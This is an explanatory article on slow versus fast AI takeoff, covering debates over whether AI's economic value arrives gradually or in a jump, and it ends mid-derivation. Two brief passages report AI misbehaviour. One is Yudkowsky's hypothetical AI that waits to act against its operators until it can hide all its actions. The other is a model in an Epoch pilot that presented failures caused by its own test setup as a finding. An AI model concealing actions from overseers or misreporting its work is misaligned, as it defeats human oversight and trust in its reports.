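# Slow and fast AI takeoff, and whether the value of AI arrives step by step or in one jump

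## What slow and fast takeoff mean, and what it means for value to arrive

"Takeoff" is the passage from artificial intelligence (AI) with small effects on the world to AI with overwhelming effects. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, debated how fast it would go, as recounted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions building on one another over decades or centuries and no single moment when the world changed. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, restated the gradual view and gave it a definition that much of the later debate uses.

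The argument about takeoff speed rests on another about when AI becomes useful. An AI system that does part of a job, or does the whole job but gets it wrong one time in ten, may already be valuable to its users. Or it may be worth very little until it improves past some point, and then suddenly be worth a great deal.

The terms "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" conflate three questions that can have different answers: how long the transition takes, whether AI progress jumps along the way, and whether large economic effects come before very powerful AI or only with it.

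### How long the passage takes

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from when a machine reaches roughly human-level intelligence to when a machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists his three categories: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but he did not rule out a slow one.

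Other writers also define takeoff speed by elapsed time, but they use different thresholds or endpoints. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, like Bostrom, start near human level, but they count months as fast and years as slow, so a six-month takeoff is fast on their scale and moderate on Bostrom's. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, starts earlier, when AI could perform 20% of cognitive tasks (work done by thinking), and ends when AI could perform all of them. The report's guess is that the later milestone would take 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The median gap between the two milestones in its model is three years.

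Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, prefers measures that people outside the AI companies could see. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on Planned Obsolescence, she uses the pace of physical technology, counting how many years of progress in batteries, materials or spacecraft at the old human rate the world makes in one calendar year. Even in the view she labels "slow", the world becomes unrecognisable within years of automating science, a pace Bostrom would have called moderate.

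### Whether progress jumps

A takeoff can be short without including a jump, or discontinuity. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the earlier trend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work people do.) The group measures a jump by the number of years that progress at the old rate would have taken to cover the same distance. Chess programs made a jump of a little over five years in 2007. AI Impacts excludes the trivial case in which something exists for the first time, since the first scooter of a new brand is an infinitely large advance in the number of those scooters.

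Applying the definition takes judgment, because a forecaster has to choose which trend to extend. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Matthew Barnett points out that technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before. A forecaster who extended the eighteenth-century trend would have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution, although it might look like part of a pattern over a longer span of history.

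Growth that feeds on itself can also become very fast without a sudden jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls this "continuous, but fast". A reader of *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, an essay on the debate's vocabulary, gave a numerical example. In this example, developers improve AI only by training ever larger models. The first system able to transform the world takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train, and a superintelligent one takes 10³⁴. Developers might get from the first to the second within a year, even though each step is small.

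### Whether the economy changes first

Christiano proposed that takeoff is slow if the world sees "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which output doubles. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. Takeoff is fast if the four-year doubling does not come first.

World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would take sustained growth of about 19% a year, and in this test it represents a world that weaker AI has already changed greatly. Doubling in one year is growth of 100%, and it represents the arrival of AI powerful enough to remake the economy. Any year in which output doubles also falls inside some four-year period in which output doubles, so a loose reading of "before" would count every takeoff as slow. AI Impacts' *Precedents for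 economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* therefore requires that the longer doubling finish before the shorter one begins.

On that page, AI Impacts also applies the rule to the past, checking whether output has ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. The estimates for early history are sparse, but AI Impacts found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years without first having doubled over four thousand years, and another probable case around the beginnings of agriculture.

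*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example of growth that would pass the test. It assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour, so world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output grows 3% a year, with human output in year 5 set at 100.

| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the year before |
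|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90 | |
| 2 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| 3 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| 4 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 6 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

World output more than doubles between years 1 and 5 and then doubles again in a single year, so this takeoff is slow. Even so, annual growth would go from 11%, a strong boom, to 50% in only two years. If AI output grew fivefold each year instead, the takeoff would be fast, though its curve would be just as smooth. The first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced about a third as much as people did, and world output would have risen by only about half over the preceding four years.

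Two cases fit the test awkwardly. In the first, which Barnett calls "no takeoff", world output never doubles in a year. The second is Yudkowsky's forecast. In a written exchange about the definition (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he said he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He would accept the label "fast" only if an AI consuming the solar system counted as a doubling of output. Some critics also dispute the test's use of output as a stand-in for AI's effects.

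### The quarrel over the words

In the sense that comes from Christiano, a slow takeoff includes a long period in which weaker AI greatly changes the world before very powerful AI arrives, and a fast takeoff does not. A slow takeoff in this sense means that AI affects the world sooner, not later, because Christiano's comparison holds the date of very powerful AI fixed, and in a slow takeoff AI has already had large effects by then. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* shows this with a graph in which the slow curve is higher than the fast one everywhere.

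A slow takeoff could even produce powerful systems sooner. If weaker AI is useful, AI developers will use it to build the next generation, and progress will pick up early. In a sudden takeoff, nobody makes serious use of AI in AI development until near the end. For this reason, *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* tentatively predicts that the "slow" path will take less calendar time on average. Its author had long taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes longer, and fears that policymakers will make the same mistake and conclude that they have time. The essay proposes replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". One reader objected that "soft" and "smooth" still suggest a pace ordinary people could keep up with. Another thought that no pair of words can describe a whole curve, since one person's "slow" is more than ten years and another's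 is more than six months.

Yudkowsky called the "larger impact, sooner" framing of slow takeoff disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to be further away. On his preferred graph, the slow-takeoff line starts to climb a little before the fast-takeoff line peaks, and reaches high levels later. Christiano means "sooner" relative to the arrival of very powerful AI, whereas Yudkowsky counts from today. Cotra concedes part of Yudkowsky's point, since she thinks a slower takeoff probably goes with a longer wait for fully automated science.

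She also describes a combination of views that the old vocabulary makes easy to miss. Many people who worry little about AI have come to expect AGI within a few years, but think it will take very long to transform the world. In the field's terms, they have short timelines to AGI (they think it is close) but expect an extremely slow takeoff.

### From capability to value

How soon weaker AI changes the world depends on what happens between a laboratory result and someone benefiting from it. Capability is what an AI system can do under test conditions. Reliability is how often it succeeds at a task it can do. Engineers count reliability in "nines", and each added nine, such as going from 90% to 99%, cuts failures tenfold. Deployment is the system's use in actual work. Value is what the system is worth to its users, in money saved or output gained, and only part of it shows up in gross domestic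 product.

An AI system might translate 97 in 100 contracts correctly, but a law firm gains nothing until it changes its routine to use the system. Its gain is then the translators' fees it saves, minus the price of the system, the damage from errors that slip through, and the checking cost, which is the cost of having a person check whether the AI's work is right.

Researchers often express an AI's capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. An AI with a four-hour horizon at that rate fails about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, so the horizon doesn't mean people can rely on it to do four hours of work unsupervised.

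In partial automation, AI does some of the work and people do the rest, while in full automation AI does all of it. A system that is too weak to replace a person may still provide value by helping one. AI Impacts gives the example of drivers, who have used computers to navigate for years without letting them steer. AI Impacts adds on the same page that some abilities can't be used this way, since a human driver cannot use the quick reactions of a computer that is unable to drive safely.

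Steady progress in capability can therefore produce different patterns of value. AI Impacts uses the image of boats that improve until they can reach the next island. Suppose the range of a village's boats grows by ten kilometres every year and the nearest island is sixty kilometres away. The fishermen can reach new water each year, so their catch rises steadily. The traders gain nothing for five years, then get all of the island's trade in the sixth. Someone who wants suggestions from AI and can throw away the bad ones is like the fishermen, while a firm that wants to stop checking the AI's work altogether is closer to the traders.

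Value can also rise more smoothly than capability. AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers who know this will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the gun is much better when it appears but also much more expensive. Value for money therefore hardly changes, even though bullet speed has jumped. AI Impacts offers this as theory and does not know how well the evidence supports it. Its one supporting case is nuclear weapons, which sharply increased explosive power per unit of weight but did not obviously do the same for cost-effectiveness.

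Limits on deployment can stop gains in AI capability from producing more value. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, separates "capabilities takeoff", how quickly AI itself improves around the time of AGI, from "impact takeoff", how quickly its effects grow in a particular domain. Bottlenecks and decisions about deployment affect impact takeoff much more. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines. Scientists can already design one in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time if approval and manufacture took as long as before.

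### Why the path matters

The order in which capability and value arrive affects how much warning people get. If weaker systems are already valuable, employers will reorganise some jobs early, and workers and governments will have visible changes to respond to while the systems are still limited. Astral Codex Ten adds that researchers could then test AI somewhat below human level before having to rely on anything stronger, though in a crowded, muddled setting that no single actor controlled. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think public concern might lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much work on securing a good outcome as had been done before. If most of the value arrives only at a late threshold, the conventional view may still be that transformative AI is decades away when it arrives, and people will have only the preparations they made before seeing it. A slow takeoff may also leave little time,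 as the tripling example shows. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that accelerated change would force decisions far faster than institutions were designed to make them, with no room for slow trial and error. For this reason, one participant in the dispute over terms would measure takeoff from when senior officials realise what is coming to when AI systems become capable of taking over.

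## The case that value arrives step by step

Christiano, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), argued that AI will develop as most technologies have, with cruder versions proving valuable before better ones exist. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so somebody builds it first. Before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will be a slightly less intelligent one.
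2. The worse version is nearly as useful. An AI slightly short of incredible intelligence would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
3. People see AI coming and invest heavily in it. Developers therefore make each improvement about as soon as it is worth the cost, and nobody stumbles on a huge gain that everyone else has missed.
4. Very powerful AI therefore appears in a world that weaker AI has already changed.

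Christiano calls the first two premises his basic case. He uses the third to answer people who think AGI could come as a surprise, perhaps from a small group. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to the AI before that one. He therefore expects AI that brings growth of perhaps 50% a year to come before AI that brings 100%. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage in which he puts the likely gap between them at years, rather than months or decades.

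### The premise that carries the weight

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that powerful AI will have weaker precursors, since almost every invention had some less impressive forerunner. The dispute is over the second premise, that those precursors will be useful. Christiano identified this disagreement in 2018, writing that believers in fast takeoff must think something makes weak AI systems "radically less useful". Three years later, Yudkowsky also accepted that there would be precursors, but denied that they would therefore be useful.

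The second premise is about value, and it can fail even when capability improves smoothly, for example if users gain little until mistakes become very rare.

The third premise relies on the second, because profits from weaker AI attract much of the money for stronger AI. Investors can also fund AI in the hope of later profits, and Christiano said in his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky that he expected much of the spending to be speculative in this way. Such spending would make AI's capability rise smoothly, but it would do less to smooth the rise in its value, since investors might spend for years on systems that few customers could use.

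In that exchange Christiano also put rough numbers on the third premise. He guessed that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development and about $100 billion on computer hardware research. He expected something more like trillions before takeoff. He thought that with that much money in the field, a single team could no longer pull far ahead with one clever idea. He said that a jump in total spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

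A new method could still replace the one that everybody has invested in. Christiano replies that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one and needs work to catch up. In a small field, nobody pays attention to the new method until it has overtaken the old one. In a big field, people notice earlier and start spending on it well before then, as he thinks they did with solar power, digital computers and early automobiles. An observer can then plot the progress of both methods and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He expects the same when AI overtakes people in a given kind of work. Once AI's output in that work roughly equals people's, the time to takeoff depends on how long AI needs to become twice as useful, which he guessed would be about a year.

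### How often technologies have jumped

Christiano thinks his basic case has a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The most thorough check on that record is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. The researchers looked for inventions that seemed likely to have broken a trend, such as the cotton gin, and then found historical data on their performance. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units and had been rising by two a year, and five years later an invention took it to 800. That is a hundred years of progress in five, so the invention counts as a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump "large" if it covered at least a century, and "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to fall well outside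 it.

They examined 38 trends and found ten events that produced large, robust jumps.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
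| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

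On average, jumps of this kind account for 14% of the total progress in a trend. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. The two AI trends in the collection contained no jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest, which the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, although the researchers had only two earlier years to compare AlexNet's result with.

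These results favour Christiano, though how common jumps are depends on how one counts them. About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump at some point in their recorded history, so it is not unusual for a technology to jump once. But a jump at any particular moment is much rarer, since only 1.4% of new data points made one. Christiano's case depends on the second figure, because he needs a jump to be unlikely just as AI becomes powerful enough to remake the economy. AI Impacts sides with him, writing on its AGI page that no argument it has seen justifies thinking a large jump in AI more likely than the very low rate for technology in general, though it regards the question as open.

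Most of the measures in the table are also physical, so a jump in them isn't necessarily a jump in value. Grace's account of the findings, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), describes the Great Eastern as a commercial failure that never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The Paris Gun threw shells 25 miles into the air, but they were small and too inaccurate to hit any target smaller than a city. Some inventions that people credit with enormous benefits left no jump in the data. Penicillin, for example, did not bring down American deaths from syphilis more than ten years ahead of the trend.

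Two of the ten events count against the second premise. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903, but they were no use for crossing the Atlantic nonstop until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909. Grace calculates that if it had had the range, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. By 1919, when an aeroplane first had the range, it crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Missiles brought a jump in speed for a similar reason. An unpowered missile has to leave at enormous speed to cross an ocean, so any missile with the range would be far faster than a plane. The first of them cut the shortest time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. In both cases the weaker versions improved every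 year but had almost no value for crossing an ocean. Somebody who had watched the range and speed of rockets could have predicted the missile jump, so a jump in value need not come as a surprise.

### Why nuclear weapons were different

Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace lists four features that may help explain the jump. The bombs used nuclear fission, a new energy source that releases far more energy from a given mass than any chemical reaction. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time scientists understood that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale. And a chain reaction needs a critical mass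 of material, below which it dies out.

The last two features correspond to failures of Christiano's premises. The third premise failed because nobody could spend decades improving weak fission bombs without knowing that fission bombs were possible. The second failed because fission bombs need a critical mass, so a bomb with somewhat too little material was much worse than one with enough. Christiano wrote in 2018 that he would be fairly persuaded of a fast takeoff if its supporters had arguments as strong as those for expecting a jump in nuclear weapons. The arguments he had heard, such as a missing "secret sauce" or a sudden click of understanding, did not convince him that AI had anything like a critical mass.

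### Doublings of world output

AI Impacts searched for past failures of the doubling test in the economy as a whole and found two ancient cases. The clearer one falls between 4000 and 3000 BC. In the other, output doubled over the six thousand years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

The evidence for that second case is thin. The researchers used a table of estimates from Wikipedia, most of them by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. It has few entries for the period before farming, so they had to extend a line between them. Output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and at that rate the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. A modest change in the estimates could weaken or strengthen either case. One later period nearly qualifies as another case, because output doubled in the three centuries after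 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. However, output had doubled within an earlier 1,200-year period, and it had also fallen between 1100 and 1300.

Christiano doubts the ancient figures and suspects that better ones would show gentler accelerations. He had meant his four-to-one ratio to be more abrupt than anything in the record, but later conceded that it was probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up ten thousand times. If the estimates are roughly right, growth has passed the doubling test ever since 3000 BC, even during the Industrial Revolution. The likely failures came around the time farming spread, when people changed how they produced almost everything. This is awkward for the gradual view, because those who expect AI to matter that much could take farming as the closer precedent.

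His own odds allow for this. In the discussion that followed the 2021 exchange, he put the chance of a fast takeoff by the doubling test at about 30%, and Astral Codex Ten reports a similar figure of about a third. Other participants summarised his position as 70% slow and 30% fast, which simplifies it slightly, because he also gave some weight to futures that fit neither label, such as one in which AI never causes runaway growth. He gave perhaps 10 to 20% to the more extreme kind of takeoff that Yudkowsky expects.

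### Whether smoothness depends on the choice of measure

Critics of the gradual view object that, in hindsight, one can nearly always find some measure that rose smoothly. The history of ships shows how much the choice of curve matters. Assuming linear or exponential growth, AI Impacts finds eleven jumps in the tonnage of British warships between 1637 and 1876, each equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Fitting a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply towards a fixed date, removes all eleven and cuts the Great Eastern's lead over the trend from 400 years to 11 or 13.

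The same problem arises with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. Its success seemed sudden to Go players and most AI researchers. Christiano thinks the progress would look unremarkable on a plot of playing strength against money spent, because earlier programs were often the work of one programmer and AlphaGo had a large laboratory behind it. He admitted that he did not know the history in detail. His critics replied that smooth progress inside one company during about four of the more than fifty years of work on computer Go would not have helped anyone outside that company.

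Christiano expects jumps in small, neglected fields and steady progress in crowded ones, and a related complaint is that a defender could explain any surprise by calling the surprising part a small field of its own. Before the Wright brothers, for example, powered aeroplanes were a neglected field, but flight in general, with its balloons and airships, was fairly busy. One answer is to define the field broadly and count the failures along with the successes. A single start-up may grow very fast, but an investor who holds shares in all start-ups sees much steadier growth.

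Christiano's better answer was to make predictions beforehand. He offered to bet on almost any measure of AI progress that Yudkowsky cared to name, and one result that came up during their exchange served as a small test. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. Yudkowsky at first thought it was ten to a hundred times as efficient as DeepMind's earlier system, and that this might refute Christiano outright. An outside estimate put the gain at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, which would put the new result in line with them. DeepMind then published similar results of its own, and Yudkowsky conceded the point. The episode is some evidence that Christiano was the better forecaster of benchmarks, but learning Atari games quickly had almost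 no commercial value, and smooth progress on a benchmark is little help in predicting when customers would start to pay.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to the doubling test, because Christiano chose world output as his measure in 2018, before the events the test is meant to assess. However, the result may come very late.

### From apes to humans

Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against him. The two species have similar brains and, by evolutionary standards, a recent common ancestor, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. If a slightly worse AGI compares to AGI as a chimpanzee does to a human, it will be of little use, and the second premise is false.

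Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the things that made humans powerful. Natural selection favours traits that help an animal leave more descendants in its present surroundings, so it never favoured chimpanzees for being better at science, even if a talent for science would have helped their descendants in the long run. On his account, the ability of large groups of humans to accumulate knowledge and technology was almost a side effect of changes that evolution favoured because they helped individuals. A trait that is not being selected for can change abruptly, and he thinks this happens with ordinary technology all the time.

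AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness. If a small change to a system would let it do research or work through long problems, they have strong reason to look for that change early, even if it makes the system slower or more expensive. An AI with the overall ability of a chimpanzee would therefore be very unlike a chimpanzee, because its makers would have directed its ability toward things people pay for. Christiano adds that the gap between apes and humans might mean that intelligence is unlike other technologies, or only that evolution had a different goal. The more plausible the second explanation was to begin with, the weaker the gap is as evidence about AI.

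The reply works less well for differences among people. One reader pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly ordinary size but was vastly better than most people at producing new technology. Christiano agreed that his answer is somewhat weaker here, since evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, questions whether developers will pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. If they overlook some, as evolution did, a later discovery could still produce a jump. The critique considers a very fast takeoff only slightly more likely for this reason. A response to the critique defends Christiano, arguing that even developers who searched as blindly as evolution would produce gradual gains, as long as they kept judging each system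 by how useful it was.

That defence assumes that usefulness comes in small pieces which a search can find one at a time. Yudkowsky denies this, and takes the human case as proof that a small change in design can open up a very wide range of abilities at once. *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* raises a different problem. When someone points to an ingredient that would make AI much better quickly and at little expense, a gradualist can answer that developers will add it early, and something else will then hold progress back. But the gradualist cannot give this answer about every ingredient, because a smooth takeoff requires at least one bottleneck that is slow to remove. Heavy investment, which Christiano counts on to bring useful AI sooner, would also shorten the wait for the next and stronger system. Without a slow bottleneck, that system might arrive before most firms had put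 the weaker one to work.

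## The case that value arrives in one jump

Two arguments support the view that most of AI's value will come late and all at once. Yudkowsky argues that capability will jump, so no weaker system will come close to the one that matters. Other writers accept that capability may rise smoothly, but argue that regulation, slow adoption and the work of fitting AI into a business will keep weak systems from being worth much until a system arrives that needs little of that work.

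### A jump in capability

Yudkowsky expects the economy to look roughly normal until an AI ends it. In his exchange with Christiano, he argues that a system built from nearly the same parts as a later one need not have nearly the same effects. An AI with 19 of the 20 key insights behind its successor need not have 95% of its successor's ability. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, in which neutrons split atoms and so release more neutrons. If each generation has 0.999 times as many neutrons as the last, the number falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after ten thousand generations. If the factor is 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. The first reactor, in Chicago, was almost critical (a factor of 1) an hour before it went critical, but the nuclear systems of that time produced hardly any net power.

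Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI will cross a similar threshold. He also thinks the first AI with truly general ability will not stay weak for long, because its developers could make it a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many processors, whereas evolution had no comparably quick way to enlarge the human brain.

A small gain in ability can also change what an AI does. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants to act against its operators. It would do nothing while it could hide only 95% of its actions, because it would expect to be caught, but it would act once it was certain of hiding everything. He sees similar thresholds in business, noting that no earlier company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value. The Amazon example is weaker, because it compares one winning company with its rivals. Online shopping as a whole was useful to customers long before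 Amazon was huge, and Yudkowsky concedes that industries sometimes make money before they reach their greatest invention.

He expects ordinary growth in the meantime because he thinks the economy blocks most improvements. He attributes the cost of aeroplanes, medical technology and housing mainly to regulation, so he expects cleverer designs to change little. Flawless machine translation would leave the legal barriers to trade and migration in place. The company that builds the decisive AI might also be able to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end before regulators approved it. Only an invention powerful enough to get round the rules would escape this, as Bitcoin did after earlier digital money had run into legal obstacles.

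Christiano replied by listing things AI could improve, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and power lines. He thought some governments might forbid the changes, but that the whole world probably wouldn't. Yudkowsky answered that developed countries tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. A few willing countries might not be enough to meet the doubling test. A country with a tenth of world output would have to grow to eleven times its size to double the world's output by itself.

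Yudkowsky also doubts that heavy spending on AI would prevent surprises, because the money may go to the wrong approach. He expects the decisive AI to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale. Christiano objected that if a prototype could go from doing nothing to ending the world, other prototypes should go from nothing to earning $100 billion a year, and nobody had seen that happen.

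Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a nearer test in Codex, OpenAI's then new programming model. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two. Even 10% growth in world output would not contradict his view, though he agreed that it would look more like Christiano's. Because Yudkowsky's forecast allows so many outcomes, it is hard to refute, and any one of them would be little evidence for it.

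Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that AI will probably bring a point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, before growth in world output accelerates. He therefore opposes using the doubling test to define takeoff. His argument doesn't depend on a jump in capability. If he is right, governments could learn little from ordinary growth about how much time they had left.

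### A jump in value alone

According to the integration argument, a much better and more convenient generation of AI will arrive before firms have finished installing the previous one. The best-known version of the argument is in *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024). He compared the AI of the time to a clever employee five minutes into a new job. The AI knew nothing about the company, could think about a problem for only the equivalent of a few minutes, and could hardly use a computer. He expected developers to remove these limits by 2027. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a company like a new hire, reads its documents, uses its software and works alone for weeks to finish a project.

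Models that fall short of a drop-in worker need a lot of what Aschenbrenner called "schlep", the tedious work of changing routines and building infrastructure around them. He thought it plausible that this work would take longer than building the drop-in worker. In that case, firms would still be getting little from the weaker models when the drop-in worker arrived, and they could put it to work almost immediately. He called the result a "sonic boom" and claimed only that the rise in economic value "could be somewhat discontinuous".

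Suppose an insurer needs three years to rebuild its claims department around a model that would cut costs by 20%. After two years, a drop-in worker goes on sale that cuts costs by 60% and takes a month to set up. The insurer's savings go from nothing to 60% in a month, even if the underlying models improved steadily. An insurer that saw this coming might never start rebuilding, because it would not have time to earn back the expense. If other firms also wait for this reason, the jump will be larger.

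The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, agrees that a truly humanlike AI would spread very quickly, but he explains the limited value of weaker systems differently. He argues that companies hire people all the time, and an AI worker would be easier to take on, since it could read a firm's files in minutes and the firm could copy one it had already vetted. Patel concludes that if AI spreads slowly, it is because it lacks abilities that jobs require, above all the ability to learn at work. He describes a biologist whose job includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model for this task. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and Patel argues that nobody will pay to train a model for every detail like this in every job.

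Patel adds a reason to expect a large rise in value once AI matches the best people. The best people contribute a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, whereas copies of a model are all about equally able. Yet he expects the missing ability, learning on the job, to come gradually. He also thinks that competitors will copy each advance and that reaching human level may take another five to ten years. He forecasts that AI companies will earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work, so a great deal of value would come from systems that fall short of a complete worker.

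Patel and Aschenbrenner disagree about how much a firm could gain from existing models by installing them properly. If integration is the main obstacle, firms could gain a lot, and AI companies have begun to bet on this. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* (Liang, June 2026) described a race to hire "forward deployed engineers", who install AI at customers' businesses. By August, according to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had announced a $1 billion investment in an organisation of such engineers, and OpenAI had set up a separate Deployment Company. *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic* (Hale, October 2026) reported that the two companies were deploying thousands of them.

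This spending supports Aschenbrenner's premise that models short of a drop-in worker take a lot of work to install. It also makes his jump less likely, because as the engineers finish that work, they leave less unused value for the next system to release. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Because these companies were all Anthropic customers, the interviews can't show how common such gains are, but they show that some firms get value from imperfect systems.

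Agents that need hardly any installation have spread very fast. Employees have begun to bring personal agents, such as Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots, from home to work. *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* (Lorica, 2026) cites workplace monitoring data in which Muse had touched corporate data at 6% of companies on its launch day and at 39% within six weeks. Dots reached 18% in two weeks, helped by its launch inside ChatGPT. These figures fit the claim that firms take up AI quickly when it takes little effort to adopt, but they count a company even if only one employee's agent touched its data. The uses Lorica describes are simple and repetitive, such as finding overdue invoices and going through bug reports.

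No drop-in worker had arrived by late 2026, judging by tests at one employer, the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave leading models tasks from its own work and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to write that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published the following month, reports that none of six models, including newer versions of both, met the employee standard.

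Hong and colleagues think this may explain why AI's economic effects trail its benchmark scores. Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements can still help, but a person has to find and fix every mistake. Once a model meets all the requirements for a task, people hand the task over to it. Epoch had already handed over basic charts, and dropped them from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt.

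Value may therefore jump within each task and still rise gradually across the economy. If a firm has a hundred tasks and AI becomes good enough at ten of them each year, the firm's gains come in a hundred small jumps spread over ten years. For the total to jump, AI must become good enough at many tasks at about the same time. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker would have this effect because its new abilities, such as learning about a company and working alone for weeks, matter in almost every office job.

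### Growth that stays small until late

Output can also take off late without any delay in adoption. The reasoning behind *a slow takeoff might still look fast* is easiest to see if human output stays at 1 and AI output multiplies by *g* each year. If AI output is now *a*, total output is 1 + *a* this year and 1 + *ga* next year. It at least doubles over the year if

1 + *ga* ≥ 2(1 + *a*), which means *a* ≥ 1/(*g* − 2).

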